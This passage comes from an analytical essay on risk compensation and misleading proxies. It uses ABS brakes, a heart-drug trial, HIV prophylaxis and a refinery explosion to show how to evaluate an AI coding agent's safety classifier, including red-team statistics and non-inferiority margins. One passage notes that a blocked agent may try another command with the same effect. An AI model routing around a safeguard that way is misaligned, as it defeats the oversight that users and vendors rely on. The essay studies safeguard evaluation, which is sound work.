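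That result is compatible with a full offset, but also with a modest benefit that the study was too small to detect. By the events formula, detecting a 15% fall with 80% power takes about 1,200 accidents, and a 10% fall takes about 2,800. In Britain, *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) later collected reports of 1,684 accidents from about 21,000 car owners. Drivers with ABS had about 10% fewer accidents, but only 3% fewer after adjusting for differences in drivers, mileage and cars. Even with this large sample, the adjusted estimate was imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 12% fewer accidents to 7% more.

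The Munich study has two other problems. Aschenbrenner and Biehl recorded driving style at least a year after the last of the accidents they counted, so they could not show that the riskier driving had caused any of them. The severity of the accidents is also in dispute. Evans argues in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the brakes reduced harm overall, because the crashes they seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, cites the same research as evidence of rather more accidents with ABS. In a one-year extension of the study, accidents were about equally frequent and severe in both groups, but the ABS taxis had more on slippery roads.

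Later studies disagree about whether drivers compensate. On the route between Oslo and its airport, taxis with ABS followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds, and taxis without it by 2.8 seconds. But when the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, studied ordinary drivers on real roads, those with ABS did not drive faster, brake harder or accelerate faster than the others. A separate NHTSA study of observed speeds found only a slight upward trend with ABS that was not significant.

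Even so, in US data from 1989 to 1993, cars with ABS had 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. Drivers' speed and braking had not visibly changed, so they did not predict this increase. In Munich, by contrast, behaviour had changed without a clear change in accidents. The US increase probably arose partly because many drivers didn't know how to use the new brakes, and pumped the pedal or let go when it vibrated. That would be a side effect of the safeguard rather than risk compensation.

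*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) repeated the analysis for NHTSA with data from 1995 to 2007. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes had fallen to 9%, and Kahane and Dang still had no convincing explanation for it. Cars with ABS were in 6% fewer crashes of all kinds, but their rate of fatal crashes was almost unchanged. Someone using total crashes as a proxy for deaths would therefore have expected ABS to save lives.

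The results for slippery roads, where ABS is most likely to activate, show where this proxy went wrong:

| Type of crash (cars on wet, snowy or icy roads) | Change in all crashes | Change in fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with another vehicle, ABS driver at fault | −37% | −12% |
| Side impact with a fixed object | +43% | +85% |
| Rollover as first event | +12% | +52% |
| Other run-off-road crash | +3% | +17% |
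| Collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | +8% | none |
| All types together | −16% | +1% |

For almost every type of crash, all crashes and fatal crashes changed in the same direction, although some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The totals changed differently because run-off-road crashes make up a much larger share of fatal crashes than of all crashes. Within a type, milder crashes therefore predicted the direction of the effect on fatal crashes fairly well, but its size poorly.

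The average also hid differences between drivers. Kahane and Dang cite an analysis by Harless and Hoffer, who found that the early increase in run-off-road crashes occurred almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers with ABS were in 11% fewer. Using Israeli police records, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* similarly found that cars with safety systems received more speeding tickets, but only if their drivers had also received parking tickets.

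### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have more of them are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested that expectation with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

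According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, each patient first took the drugs openly so that doctors could see whether one worked. Only the 1,727 patients who responded, about three quarters of those recruited by March 1989, were then randomly assigned either their drug or a placebo, without knowing which. The proxy had therefore already improved in all of these patients before the comparison of death rates began.

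The researchers stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs multiplied the death rate by about 2.4, causing one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers continued the trial with moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part early too, again because of excess deaths.

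This is a clear example of the surrogate paradox. Patients with irregular beats were at higher risk, and the drugs suppressed those beats, but the drugs also killed people in some other way. Risk compensation can't explain the excess deaths, because patients didn't know whether they were taking the drug. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes the deaths to arrhythmia and to shock after another heart attack, and describes the underlying mechanisms as unknown.

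Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other nonlethal problems were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only these would have made the drugs look harmless. Counting them together with deaths would have diluted the difference in deaths. A vendor that validates a proxy against moderate incidents could likewise miss an increase in serious harm.

Deaths were common in these patients and the effect was large, so the trial could show that the proxy was wrong. By the events formula, detecting a 2.4-fold rise takes about 50 deaths, and the trial had 89. At the running example's rate of 2.8 incidents per million sessions, a vendor would need about 5 million sessions per group to detect the same rise.

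### HIV prophylaxis and condom use

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), the drug people take to avoid catching HIV, is the clearest example of risk compensation alongside a large net benefit. Analysts who looked for compensation mostly used condom use and rates of other sexually transmitted infections, such as gonorrhoea, as proxies. Before PrEP, both were sensible indicators of HIV risk because the same behaviour exposes people to all of these infections.

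Early evidence on whether PrEP led people to take more sexual risk conflicted. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* cites a French survey in which up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less. But none of the trials completed by then had found that participants took more sexual risk. Most of those trials were placebo-controlled, so they can't show how people behave once they know they are protected.

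When people knew they were taking PrEP, some did use condoms less. *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers* summarises open-label studies in which condom use fell among some men, particularly those who were already having sex without condoms. The review found no evidence of this among female sex workers, although the data were limited. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic over two years. Their condom use fell, but their number of partners and their drug use stayed about the same. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change PrEP caused.

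PROUD, the British trial that gave people PrEP either immediately or a year later, measured HIV infections directly. Three people in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group. PrEP reduced infections per year of follow-up by 86%. Because the trial was open-label, participants knew when they were taking PrEP, so this figure already includes the effect of any extra risk they took. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in the two groups, although some people on PrEP seemed to have taken more risk.

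Data on whole populations are harder to interpret. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study, notes that condom use fell and other infections rose in high-risk groups as PrEP spread, but that it is unclear whether PrEP was the cause. In the Australian state of New South Wales, HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell by 25%, from 295 in the year before a rapid roll-out of PrEP to 221 in the year after. A forecast based on condom use or gonorrhoea would have predicted a rise. Better testing and treatment may have contributed to the fall, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the PROUD trial, but both found a change in the same direction.

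Better detection may also explain part of the increase in other infections. PrEP users in the Madrid study had check-ups every three months, and frequent tests find infections that cause no symptoms, so diagnoses can rise even if people catch no more infections. Modelling cited in *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers* suggests that regular testing and treatment may even limit the spread of other infections.

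PrEP doesn't protect against gonorrhoea or chlamydia, so people who take it and stop using condoms may have a lower risk of HIV but a higher risk of other sexually transmitted infections. An agent safeguard could also reduce one harm while increasing another. If a classifier reliably blocked deletions but missed leaks of secrets, and users supervised less because they felt safe, deletions could fall while leaks rose. A vendor that measured only deletions would miss the rise in leaks. Measuring only supervision would show that users had become less careful, but not that deletions had fallen.

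The average also depends on whether the people who drop one protection are using the other. Jenness, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation*, accounted for this by simulating a fall in condom use that varied with how reliably people took PrEP. Someone who gives up condoms and forgets to take PrEP is taking more risk because of protection they don't have. Few studies measure both behaviours together, and *HIV Preventive Measures’ Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, a review of research in West and Central Africa, found only one. In that study, people used both PrEP and condoms correctly in 30% of sexual encounters and neither correctly in the 11% that carried most of the danger.

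Studies of PrEP also use the term "risk compensation" in different ways. *Questioning risk compensation* reserves the term for riskier behaviour that completely cancels a reduction in risk, as in homeostasis theory. PROUD is strong evidence against risk compensation in that sense, but it is compatible with a small offset, which would count under the definition used here. *Give PrEP a chance* also separates risk compensation from disinhibition, in which people stop restraining themselves, for instance because they are drunk. A fall in condom use alone doesn't show which of these happened.

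### Minor injuries and the Texas City refinery

In 1931, the American insurance official Herbert Heinrich published a ratio that shaped industrial safety for decades. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor injuries would reduce major ones by the same proportion, which made the minor-injury rate a convenient proxy for the major-injury rate.

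Critics have attacked both Heinrich's figures and the inference drawn from them. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check the figures, because the records behind them are not available. The inference is the weaker part, because a ratio of 29 to 1 doesn't show that the two kinds of accident had the same causes. Suppose a refinery records 100 minor injuries a year, 95 from slips, falls and hand tools and 5 from leaks. If better shoes and handrails halve the first group, the injury rate falls by nearly half, but the danger of an explosion stays the same.

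On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Operators had overfilled a tower while restarting a unit, and flammable liquid escaped and caught fire. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) investigated how BP managed safety. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates before the explosion but had not emphasised process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had wrongly treated the better injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The Department of Energy (2007), which circulated the lessons to its own sites, wrote that relying on injury rates had created a false sense of confidence.

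One explosion at a site with good injury figures proves little, since even a well-run refinery can be unlucky. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reported that the panel found material safety deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries, which is better evidence because it shows the problem extended beyond the one that exploded. The findings show that a company can lower its injury rate for years without dealing with its most serious hazards, though they don't show that injury rates and explosions are unrelated across the industry.

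A long record without explosions would not have been a much better proxy. By the rule of three, thirty years without an explosion at a refinery rules out only rates above about one every ten years. The CSB asked BP to adopt new safety indicators and a better system for reporting incidents. Useful indicators for a refinery would include failed alarms, overdue inspections and small leaks, because these can lead to an explosion. For a coding agent, the closest equivalents are production credentials on a developer's laptop and untested backups.

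### Why some proxies did better than others

| Case | Main evidence | Forecast from the proxy | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS in Munich taxis | Random assignment | Riskier driving, so more accidents | No significant change in accidents |
| ABS in US cars | Crash records, 1995–2007 | 6% fewer crashes, so fewer deaths | Fatal crashes almost unchanged |
| Heart drugs | Placebo-controlled trial | Fewer irregular beats, so fewer deaths | Deaths more than doubled |
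| PrEP | Open-label randomised trial | Fewer condoms, so more HIV | HIV infections fell 86% |
| Injury prevention at BP | Investigation after one disaster | Fewer injuries, so a safer refinery | Explosion that killed 15 |

The largest errors came from effects that bypassed the proxy. PrEP blocks HIV whether or not people use condoms, and the heart drugs caused deaths even though they suppressed irregular beats. The first effect made outcomes better than the proxy suggested and the second made them worse, so an analyst can't correct for both with one general rule. Trials had to count infections and deaths to reveal these effects.

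The strength of the direct protection also matters. If a safeguard removes a share e of the risk in each exposure, people have to multiply their exposure by 1 ÷ (1 − e) to cancel the benefit. *Questioning risk compensation* reports that PrEP is more than 99% effective, so someone who takes it reliably would need about 100 times as much exposure. Anti-lock brakes have an expected benefit of 10 to 15%, which driving that is 11 to 18% more dangerous would cancel. The safeguard in the running example halves the harm rate in auto-approved sessions, so giving the agent work that is twice as dangerous would cancel the benefit. A modest change in behaviour is therefore a much more serious warning when the safeguard is weak than when it is very strong.

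Minor events were most informative when they shared a cause with the severe ones. On slippery roads, crashes in which a car left the road became more common at every level of severity. By contrast, slips on a refinery floor and overfilled towers have little in common except the site. A vendor could therefore compare minor and serious incidents of the same type, such as deletions in the wrong directory, and count leaked secrets separately.

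Whether people compensate depends partly on what they notice. According to Pfafferott, an OECD expert group that reviewed how drivers adapt to safety measures expected more adaptation when drivers can perceive a measure's effect, get immediate feedback, feel safer and gain room to drive differently. By these criteria, a classifier that replaces permission prompts should lead users to compensate more than one that runs unnoticed, because they see the prompts disappear and save time. Nobody has tested this prediction with AI agents.

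### How far the lessons apply to software agents

The comparison with software is limited because researchers in these fields have data on the harm itself. Kahane and Dang could use a national census of fatal crashes, and doctors know which of their trial patients have died. A vendor that relied on a bad proxy for agents might never collect the data needed to discover that it was bad.

Drivers and PrEP users also risk their own lives and health, while a developer who stops reading prompts may risk an employer's database or a customer's personal data. This could make risk compensation smaller, because a safeguard that protects someone else barely changes the developer's own risk. It could also mean the developer was never very careful. Studies of drivers can't show which effect is larger.

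Unlike a car, an agent can also respond to the safeguard. A coding agent whose command is blocked, for example, may try a different command with the same effect. A rise in dangerous attempts after a safeguard launches could therefore come from the agent, the user or both, and a theory of human risk-taking covers only the user's part.

AI agents also change faster than cars. Kahane and Dang combined thirteen years of crash data and found similar effects on run-off-road crashes in older and newer cars. AI vendors replace their models within months, so a relationship between behaviour and harm may no longer hold by the time there are enough incidents to measure it. Many AI incidents may also happen at the same time, because a faulty classifier update can reach every user on the same day, whereas drivers mostly crash one at a time.

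## What can a study conclude when there are too few incidents?

Suppose a vendor gives a safeguard to a random half of its users, and each half runs a million sessions. Users with the safeguard have 5 serious irreversible incidents and users without it have 3. The vendor could truthfully report "no significant increase in harm", but that report would also have been true if the counts had been 7 and 1.

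### The interval for two small counts

If the safeguard makes no difference, each of the eight incidents is equally likely to fall in either group. A split of 7 to 1 or wider would then occur by chance about 7% of the time, so only a split of 8 to 0 would be significant at the 5% level. Even if the safeguard tripled the harm rate, all eight incidents would fall in its group only about 10% of the time, so the study would miss the increase about 90% of the time.

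A confidence interval shows this weakness, which the word "significant" hides. Wei, Wang and Yin (2022), in *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19*, describe an exact method for two small counts. It treats the total number of incidents as fixed and estimates the share, π, that falls in the treated group. With equal numbers of sessions, π = R ÷ (1 + R), where R is the rate ratio. Here the observed share is 5 out of 8, with an exact 95% interval from 24% to 91%. Since R = π ÷ (1 − π), the rate ratio is 1.7, with an interval from 0.3 to 11, so the safeguard may have cut harm by two thirds, multiplied it by more than ten, or had an effect anywhere in between.

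The exact method gives wide intervals, but narrower alternatives can miss the true effect too often. With ten cases in total, the exact intervals that Wei and colleagues tested contained the true effect at least 96% of the time. For certain true effects, some of the narrower intervals contained it only 86% or 87% of the time.

Medical researchers also mistake wide intervals for evidence of safety. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, 2025) discusses a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban whose investigators reported no increase in severe bleeding in one group of patients. The estimated ratio was 0.86, but the interval ran from 0.40 to 1.87, so the drug could have nearly doubled the risk.

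Calculating a study's power afterwards, from the effect it observed, doesn't help us interpret the result. Schmidt compares two results with the same p-value of 0.71 and the same "observed power" of 7%. One has an interval from 0.39 to 1.91 and the other from 0.99 to 1.01. We can conclude almost nothing from the first result, but the second rules out any effect large enough to matter.

Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect can influence policy. In the 1970s, a consultant studied twenty Virginia intersections that had begun to allow right turns at red lights. According to Statistics Done Wrong's *Statistical power and underpowered statistics*, there were 308 accidents before the change and 337 after it. Because the difference was not statistically significant, the consultant concluded that the change had no effect on safety. If the counts were independent, the 95% interval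 for the change in accidents runs from a 6% fall to a 28% rise. More states then allowed the turns, and larger studies later found clear increases in collisions.

### A margin set in advance

A study can show that any increase in harm from a safeguard is smaller than a stated limit, called a non-inferiority margin, but no study can show that the effect is exactly zero. Before seeing any results, the vendor chooses the smallest increase it would consider unacceptable, say 30%. The safeguard then passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate ratio is below 1.3, whether or not the interval includes 1. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a two-sided version for AI safety experiments, with both limits fixed in advance.

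The events formula needs one change, which is to measure the distance from the margin, M, instead of from 1:

D ≈ (zα/2 + zβ)² × (1 + R)² ÷ (R × (ln M − ln R)²)

The table uses 80% power and the running example's starting rate of 2.8 incidents per million sessions. The last column assumes that the safeguard lowers that rate to 2.4, as it does when q doubles.

| Margin | Incidents, if harm is unchanged | Sessions per group, if harm is unchanged | Sessions per group, if harm falls 14% |
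|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 65 | 12 million | 8.5 million |
| 1.8 | 91 | 16 million | 11 million |
| 1.3 | 456 | 81 million | 35 million |
| 1.1 | 3,460 | 617 million | 98 million |

A study would need 256 million sessions per group to show that the safeguard reduced harm, but only 35 million to show that it did not raise harm by 30% or more. The second conclusion is weaker but may be enough to justify keeping the safeguard. However, this margin of 1.3 still allows up to 0.84 extra incidents per million sessions, so a vendor with 100 million sessions a month would be accepting up to 84 more serious incidents every month.

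Drug regulators have used margins for rare harms. Long-acting beta agonists, which relax the muscles around the airways, raise the risk of death from asthma when patients take them alone. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2017), required manufacturers to test whether they were safe in combination with inhaled steroids. Three trials in adults and adolescents had to rule out a doubling of serious asthma events, and all three did. Across the three trials, there were 116 events with the combination and 105 with steroids alone, a ratio of 1.10 with an interval from 0.85 to 1.44. The FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combined drugs, but noted that it had not designed the trials to rule out any increase at all.

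A fourth trial, in children, had a looser margin of 2.7. Its interval ran from 0.73 to 2.27, so the trial met its target without ruling out a doubling of risk.

Nearly all of these events were hospital admissions. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Combination therapy for asthma in adults is safe, study confirms* reports only three intubations and two deaths. Even if all five had occurred in the same group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trials also excluded people with life-threatening asthma. They therefore ruled out an increase beyond the margin in serious events as a whole, but could not do so for deaths. A vendor that met a margin on all data loss might likewise be unable to rule out an increase in unrecoverable loss.

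Margins can also tighten in stages. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked makers of diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in heart attacks and similar events before approval. If the upper bound on the risk ratio was still above 1.3, they generally had to run another trial after approval to rule out a 30% increase. Under the guidance, an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. *A randomized, placebo-controlled study of the cardiovascular safety* of omarigliptin, one such drug, needed 632 patients with an event for 90% power at the 1.3 margin. A vendor could likewise rule out a doubling before it widens a release and a 30% increase afterwards.

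The FDA later dropped this rule. Its *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the guidance, explains that none of the completed trials had found a higher risk of the heart problems in question and some had found a lower risk. Advisers wanted further trials to depend on warning signs in a drug's own data. The agency kept the useful practice of including enough high-risk patients. For a coding agent, this would mean recruiting users whose agents can access production systems, since those users have more incidents per session.

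Careless measurement can help a safeguard pass a non-inferiority study. Suppose 40 incidents occur with a safeguard and 28 without it. The upper bound is 2.3, so the safeguard fails a margin of 1.8. If reviewers also wrongly confirm 100 harmless cases in each group, the counts become 140 and 128, the upper bound falls to 1.4, and the safeguard passes. The 2008 guidance required an independent committee to judge each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Blinding the committee removes bias between groups, but the committee also has to be strict enough to exclude false incidents.

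### What a clean record is worth

A study with no incidents cannot estimate a rate ratio. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking, for any zero count, how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they followed, and for how long. The rule of three gives the upper bound on the rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind.

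Red-team evaluations send a model prompts designed to make it misbehave. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate, pu, and an acceptable one, ps. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For zero harmful outputs in n prompts, it is

((1 − pu) ÷ (1 − ps))ⁿ

When a study finds no incidents, the strength of that evidence is the probability of finding none if the rate is elevated, divided by the probability of finding none if the rate is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is elevated by this ratio gives the new odds, so a result with a ratio near 1 barely changes them. If a study of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, finds no incidents, the ratio is 0.77 for an elevated rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely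 would lower the probability of the elevated one from 50% to 44%.

For a given benchmark size, finding no incidents is weaker evidence that the rate is acceptable when the harm is rarer. The table shows how many prompts without an incident it would take to reduce the odds that the rate is elevated by a given factor, if the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Reduction in the odds | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
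|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row a developer needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires the 100-fold reduction. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 14 per million, and every harm rate in the running example is lower than that.

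These sample sizes are optimistic because they are large enough only if the model produces no harmful outputs during the test. The table shows how strong the evidence from such a result would be, but not how likely a developer is to get it. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 200, a model with exactly that rate would produce an average of about 2.3 harmful outputs in 458 prompts, and would produce none only 10% of the time.

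The formula also assumes that the trials are approximately independent. Benchmarks often contain many variations of one prompt, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per family and an intracluster correlation of 0.1, Kaur's design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153. The likelihood ratio then rises from 0.77 to roughly 0.93. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each prompt three times and found that about 82% of prompt-model pairs never failed, while a small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures. Asking the same safe prompts again would therefore add little evidence.

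More discriminating tests provide evidence more efficiently than longer ones. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. A passive benchmark with an elevated rate of 0.001 would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. If the attackers would succeed against 90% of both kinds of model, their failure would not change the odds. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, developers have to try the attack on a model they know is unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost none report the result.

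Kaur's trials are prompts sent to a model, so they include no users who might supervise an agent less because it has safeguards. Finding no incidents on test prompts limits the harm to expect in real use only if the two are linked, and risk compensation can weaken that link.

The formula also applies to sessions. In the running example, harm occurs in 3.6 per million sessions if the safeguard only reassures people and 2.4 per million if it works, both with q at 0.4. A company with 100,000 clean sessions gets a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which lowers the probability that the safeguard is useless from a prior of 50% to 47%.

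### Tipping points in the running example

When harm data are this weak, an analyst can start from the change in behaviour and use a tipping-point analysis to find how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2026) recommend this method for missing data when analysts can't easily choose values for the unknown quantities beforehand (*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*).

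Telemetry shows that the auto-approve rate, q, has doubled to 0.4. The unknown is rA, the harm rate in auto-approved sessions, which the designers expected to fall from 6 to 3 per million. Harm returns to its old level of 2.8 when 0.4 × rA + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, which gives rA = 4. With rA at 3, as shown earlier, the benefit disappears when q reaches 0.8. More generally, the two tipping points lie on one curve, rA = 2 + 0.8 ÷ q:

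| Auto-approve rate, q | Benefit disappears if rA reaches | Share of harm in auto-approved sessions the safeguard must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 22% |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 2.8 | 53% |

This replaces a question about rare incidents with one that researchers can partly answer by testing. At q = 0.4, a classifier that is the only check on auto-approved sessions can miss up to two thirds of dangerous actions before harm rises. In the earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of Anthropic's real overeager actions, which is below that limit, and 81% of Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, which is above it. If real attempts were a mixture of these two kinds, harm would rise only if more than about three quarters were ambiguous requests.

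The benefit also disappears if rM, the harm rate in manually approved sessions, rises from 2 to 2.7, even with q at 0.4 and rA at 3. rA will be higher than the classifier tests suggest if users move their riskiest work to auto-approval.

Someone still has to judge whether a tipping point is plausible. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* advises that neither the experts who make this judgement nor the people questioning them should know the tipping point in advance. For example, a vendor could ask its engineers to estimate the classifier's miss rate before anyone calculates that the tipping point is two thirds.

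### A Bayesian update

Bayesian analysis combines the incident counts with prior beliefs about π, the share of incidents in the safeguard group. The analyst expresses these beliefs as a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like earlier counts. Adding the new counts to these parameters gives the updated distribution. If π is then probably above one half, harm has probably risen.

Three hypothetical analysts all know that q doubled. The first trusts the classifier tests and expects harm of 2.4 per million sessions with the safeguard and 2.8 without it. This analyst is as confident as if they had already seen 10 million sessions in each group, so their prior is beta(24, 28). The second thinks the safeguard only reassures people, so their prior is beta(36, 28). The third uses a flat prior, beta(1, 1). The table gives each analyst's probability that the safeguard raised harm with no incident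 data, after 5 incidents against 3, and after 50 against 30.

| Prior belief | No incidents yet | After 5 against 3 | After 50 against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard works, beta(24, 28) | 29% | 40% | 92% |
| Flat, beta(1, 1) | 50% | 75% | 99% |
| Safeguard only reassures, beta(36, 28) | 84% | 88% | 99% |

After eight incidents, the analysts' answers range from 40% to 88%, mostly because they started with different beliefs. They nearly agree after 80 incidents. A study with few incidents should therefore report its result under several priors, including one that a critic of the safeguard would accept.

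The flat prior isn't neutral either, because it gives a 25% chance that the safeguard more than triples harm and a 25% chance that it cuts harm by more than two thirds. Few engineers would think both outcomes are that likely. Pfizer also used a weak prior in its Covid vaccine trial, as Wei and colleagues describe, but that prior carried less weight than two cases, and the trial had 170.

Analysts who disagree about the probability that a safeguard is harmful can still agree on whether to keep it. If keeping a harmful safeguard is as bad as withdrawing a good one, an analyst would withdraw it when that probability is above 50%. After eight incidents, the first analyst would keep it and the other two would withdraw it. If keeping a harmful one is three times as bad, the limit drops to 25%, and all three would withdraw it. But the first analyst's probability was already 29% before the study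 began, so the eight incidents were unlikely to matter much.

### What a study report should specify

Most of these choices can change the conclusion, so the vendor should write them down before the launch. Detection needs the most care. Wei and colleagues show that a vaccine looks more effective than it is if tests miss more cases among vaccinated people. In the earlier example, 90% of harms in manually approved sessions are reported, but only 30% in auto-approved ones. If q doubles and rA falls to 3, the reported harm rate falls by 20%, from 1.8 to 1.44 per million, while the true rate falls by 14%. The reported fall is close to the 21% that the designers expected, so the vendor would conclude that users had offset almost none of the safeguard's benefit.

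The report also has to count incidents and trials in the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate how often a single response was harmful.

For the running example, a specification could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcomes, ranked by severity | Serious irreversible incidents, then serious losses that the user recovered from, then milder losses. Reviewers who don't know the group count each level separately, per session. |
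| Smallest harmful effect of interest | A 30% rise in serious irreversible incidents. Ruling it out takes 81 million sessions per group if harm is unchanged. |
| Proxy and expected direction | The auto-approve rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Harm should still fall, unless rA is above 4. |
| Detection sensitivity | The share of staged incidents that the vendor's process finds, measured separately for manual and automatic approval. |
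| Result that would change the decision | Release to everyone if the upper bound is below 1.3. Withdraw if the lower bound is above 1, or if tests put rA above the tipping point for the observed q. Otherwise, report the result as undecided and continue the study. |

Under this specification, the vendor with 5 incidents against 3 would report both counts, that each came from a million sessions, and a rate ratio of 1.7 with an interval from 0.3 to 11. The vendor would also state that the study did not rule out a 30% rise in harm.
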